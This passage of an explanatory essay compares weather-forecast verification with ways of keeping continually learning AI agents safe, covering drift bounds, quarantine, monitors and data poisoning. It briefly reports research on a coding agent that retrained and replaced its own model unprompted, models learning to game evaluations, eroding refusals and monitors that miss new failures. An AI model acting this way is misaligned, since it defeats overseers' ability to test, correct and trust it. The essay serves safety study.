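A shadow release resembles ECMWF's parallel run but provides less evidence. Forecasters can check both the old forecast and the new one against the same thermometer reading, whereas a user reacts only to the answer they saw. If the old version edits a file and the user replies "now fix the tests", that reply may make no sense as a response to a shadow version that asked a question instead. Shadow testing therefore works best for the first response in a session. A canary release collects reactions to the new version, but it exposes some users to a possible fault.

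Both take time, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges that stricter checks also delay useful updates. It suggests strict rules for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. An agent that can delete a customer's database might then update weekly instead of every six hours.

Companies that build on somebody else's model have a further problem, because the provider can change the weights without changing the interface. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers automatically block any update that fails their tests until someone reviews it. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime.

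A developer with access to the weights can search for revealing inputs instead of waiting for a user to send one. In *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, Xia, Tong and colleagues search for inputs on which the updated model differs most from a frozen reference, to expose what it is likely to have forgotten. The search doesn't need the original training data, but the inputs are strings of numbers instead of sentences, so they may not correspond to anything a user would type.

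### Quarantine for suspect data

ECMWF can block one satellite instrument and keep using the others. To do the same, an agent's developer would have to label every session, rating and memory with its source, and hold back suspicious ones until somebody had checked them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists four possible results of an update: accepting, revising, quarantining or ignoring it.

Removing a bad item after an agent has learned from it is harder. Suppose an agent reads a misleading note, writes a tool based on it, and then uses the tool for a week. Deleting the note leaves the tool in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad item, or on whether the problem returns once learning resumes. Recovery is harder to prove than a successful attack because it requires checking everywhere the bad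 influence could reappear, rather than showing a single success.

Quarantine should also depend on where the data came from, not on whether the agent did badly. Otherwise, developers could repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls.

### Limits on the size of an update

A low learning rate keeps each update small, as a low gain does in forecasting, but small updates add up. In the worked case, no update moved the agent by more than 0.25 points, yet the agent moved 7 points in a week.

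The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore proposes *drift bounds*, which limit a model's total distance from the version that evaluators tested. A model that exceeded the limit would automatically need a new evaluation. The article doesn't settle how to measure the distance. Distance in the weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour, since refusals can collapse suddenly. Measuring distance in behaviour requires tests like those on the 400 anchors.

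Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two related controls. One limits how much experience a system can accumulate, so that its developers can still reliably predict the effects. The other is a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable.

The best direct evidence on such limits is mixed. Protecting important weights preserved refusals much better in one of Bach and colleagues' models than in another. Limits also don't prevent changes that bypass them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being told to.

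### Replaying the archive

"Replay" has a different meaning in machine learning, where it usually refers to mixing older training data with the new so that a network doesn't forget. ECMWF did much the same with version 2 of its AI forecasting model. Chan's (2026) slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, list replay among the reasons forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be.

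Forecasters can rerun old cycles because the readings are still valid. The thermometer in St Andrews would have shown 15 degrees whatever the forecast had been. A coding agent's archive, however, depends on how the agent behaved. If staff return to the approved version after 24 updates, the sessions from those six days contain users' reactions to versions that asked too many questions. They lack many of the edits a better version would have made and users' reactions to those edits.

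Training on those sessions would also mean using feedback on older versions, which Cursor tries to avoid. It may be safer to restore the old checkpoint, correct the reward and collect new sessions. The archive would still help staff find out when the fault began, since they could run the saved versions on the anchors repeatedly.

### When the agent shapes its own data

A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but an agent's output affects the data it later learns from. Suppose a coding agent wrongly infers that a team likes long code comments. As it writes more and more of the team's code, it adds long comments, then treats them as evidence of the team's taste.

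The gain formula shows what this does to the correction. Let e be the error in the agent's belief, K the gain, and a the fraction of that error that has found its way into the data. Then

innovation = −(1 − a) × e

next error = [1 − K × (1 − a)] × e

With a gain of 0.5 and an initial error of 1:

| a | First innovation | Error after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weather) | −1.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
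| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | 1.63 |

When a is 0.9, the agent corrects itself very slowly and the innovations look reassuringly small. When a is 1, no amount of data will correct the error. The value of a can also exceed 1, for example if everyone who dislikes long comments switches to another product and the remaining users want even longer ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a feedback loop could make a model less likely to maintain its refusals. Some users object when a model refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from satisfied users could therefore learn to give in when somebody objects. Users, including those with worse purposes, would then have more reason to object.

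Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish loops in which users react to the system from those in which the system chooses its own next input, such as which tool to call. They compare learning systems with the weather, which nobody can predict far ahead, even though the equations are well understood, because tiny unmeasured differences grow. If learning agents are equally sensitive, two copies with almost the same experience could end up behaving very differently. Finding one such pair would demonstrate this sensitivity, though no number of pairs that behave alike could rule it out.

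They therefore recommend looking for *contractive* updates, which bring two copies closer together when both receive the same data. The correction step in St Andrews does this. If two forecasts differ by 1 degree, the same thermometer reading brings the analyses to within 0.31 degrees of each other. For an agent, how users respond also matters, and no developer controls that.

Users can also break a loop. Cursor argues that people complain when their work isn't done, which implies that a is small for faults that users notice. For other faults, a developer could leave some customers on the frozen reference and see whether their behaviour changes as everyone else's does. This test is an inference from the parallel run, and it would fail if both groups worked on the same code.

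### Judging conduct without an instrument

Forecasters can check a noon temperature forecast against a thermometer at noon. Engineers can check part of a coding agent's work in a similar way, by running tests on its code. But no instrument measures whether the agent was honest about what it had tested, or whether it should have refused the task. Anchors for conduct are human judgements, which can agree and still be wrong, for example if all the engineers overlook the same kind of security hole.

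Chan suggests *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a model is consistent without knowing the right answer. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. Similarly, a coding agent should report the same security hole whether the variable names are in English or Spanish. Such tests would catch a lesson the agent had learned for only some situations, but not a mistake it made consistently in all of them.

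Chan also suggests monitors, which are programs that check a model's outputs or activations during use. In February 2026, Chan wrote that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably wouldn't be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate such monitors on the released version of the model. After the model has learned more, a monitor may raise alarms about things the model now handles well and miss new kinds of failure.

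### Hostile data, and tests that leak

Weather centres mostly deal with accidental faults, but an attacker can look for data that pass the checks, and may not need inside knowledge to do so. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who know nothing about the model and can tamper only with the data for its current task.

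Large batches of ratings give little protection against manipulation. In a million evenly split thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the random error in the approval rate is only 0.05 percentage points. If 1% of the ratings come from accounts that always approve of one behaviour, its approval rate rises by 0.5 points, ten times the random error. Blocking sources is much harder when anybody can open another account. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers, everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to train a model to misbehave.

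An agent can also learn unintended lessons from tests. A balloon reading stays the same however often forecasters check their model against it, but an agent that learns from every session will also learn from test sessions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Chan both warn that a model could learn to pass its evaluations instead of becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending learning during each test, and a developer can do much the same by testing a copy of the agent and deleting the transcripts.

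Some information leaks even then. Suppose a developer tests 28 equally good versions on the 400 anchors and releases the one with the best score. Luck alone will make that version look about 2 points better than it is. If the developer does this every week, the releases will gradually become tailored to those 400 requests. Adding fresh requests to the fixed ones, as *RADE* proposes, would help reveal this, but people would have to judge the new requests too.

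### How much should an agent be free to learn?

Weather centres mostly correct their estimate of the atmosphere's current state, whereas a learning agent may be changing its own rules. Most of the disagreement about how to make continual learning safe comes from this difference.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, calls for updates to be bounded and legible. Bounded updates can't move an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and legible updates let people read what it has learned. The series offers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example to follow, since it keeps its memories in text files that people can edit or restore.

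One worry is that developers will lose the "last-mover advantage", which is their current ability to do safety training last and then test the result. If an agent keeps learning at work, its latest training comes from whatever the job rewards. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. For agents whose weights change, it suggests a small amount of daily training in the intended character before each new version goes into use. The examples used in that training couldn't also serve as anchors.

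However, text may not be enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in the series, argues that an AI could never invent whole new fields of knowledge through its context window alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expected in February 2026 that saved skills and context would be "plenty good enough". Both may be right, because most office work doesn't involve inventing new fields.

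Memories that people can read aren't necessarily safe. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe after saving harmless memories. An agent can also copy a text file more easily than a set of weights, so a bad lesson may spread faster as text. The main advantage of text is that people can find and delete the lesson afterwards.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, describes a compromise in which a second language model rewrites the agent's standing instructions based on which answers earned high rewards. This doesn't perform as well as training the weights, so the post suggests combining the two and making the changes that matter most for safety through the written instructions.

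To handle changing weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes keeping safety behaviour in a *stable* part of the system while a *plastic* part learns from use. ECMWF does something comparable when it fixes the form of a bias correction and lets a program estimate the numbers. But ECMWF's developers know what each equation does, while the Initiative's article says that nothing in today's networks separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

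Chan has a similar idea, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web in which experience easily changes the edges but rarely the centre. Some research in Chan's slides suggests that fine-tuning mostly adds a shallow layer around what a network already knows, which would make the centre naturally stable, but other research suggests that a skill depends on so much of the network that it can't easily be isolated. Even if the centre were protected, somebody would have to make sure that it contained the right values.

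The fourth Oxford proposal, after drift bounds, logs and separate parts, is *continuous certification*, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. According to the article, none of the four is fully developed. Cost is a serious obstacle to continuous certification, because Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to repeat continually. Running the 600 anchors on every update is manageable for a single shared agent. But if a million people each had an assistant that learned separately, testing them all once a day would take 600 million runs.

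Pacchiardi and colleagues also think it is infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update when it learns separately for each user. They would instead put copies through long periods of simulated use before release, see what behaviour develops, and train a monitor to forecast how a real system's behaviour will change. This resembles weather forecasting more than the other proposals do, but it needs simulated users who behave like real ones. Cursor trains on live sessions partly because users are hard to simulate.

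Subramani and colleagues think that AI companies will probably keep agents with unbounded, unreadable updates mostly to themselves and a few trusted partners, and release tested snapshots to everyone else as often as they can evaluate them. For the public, this would be much like ECMWF's releases. They say this arrangement could fail if open-source developers release unbounded learners that work much better, because companies would then be under pressure to release theirs too.
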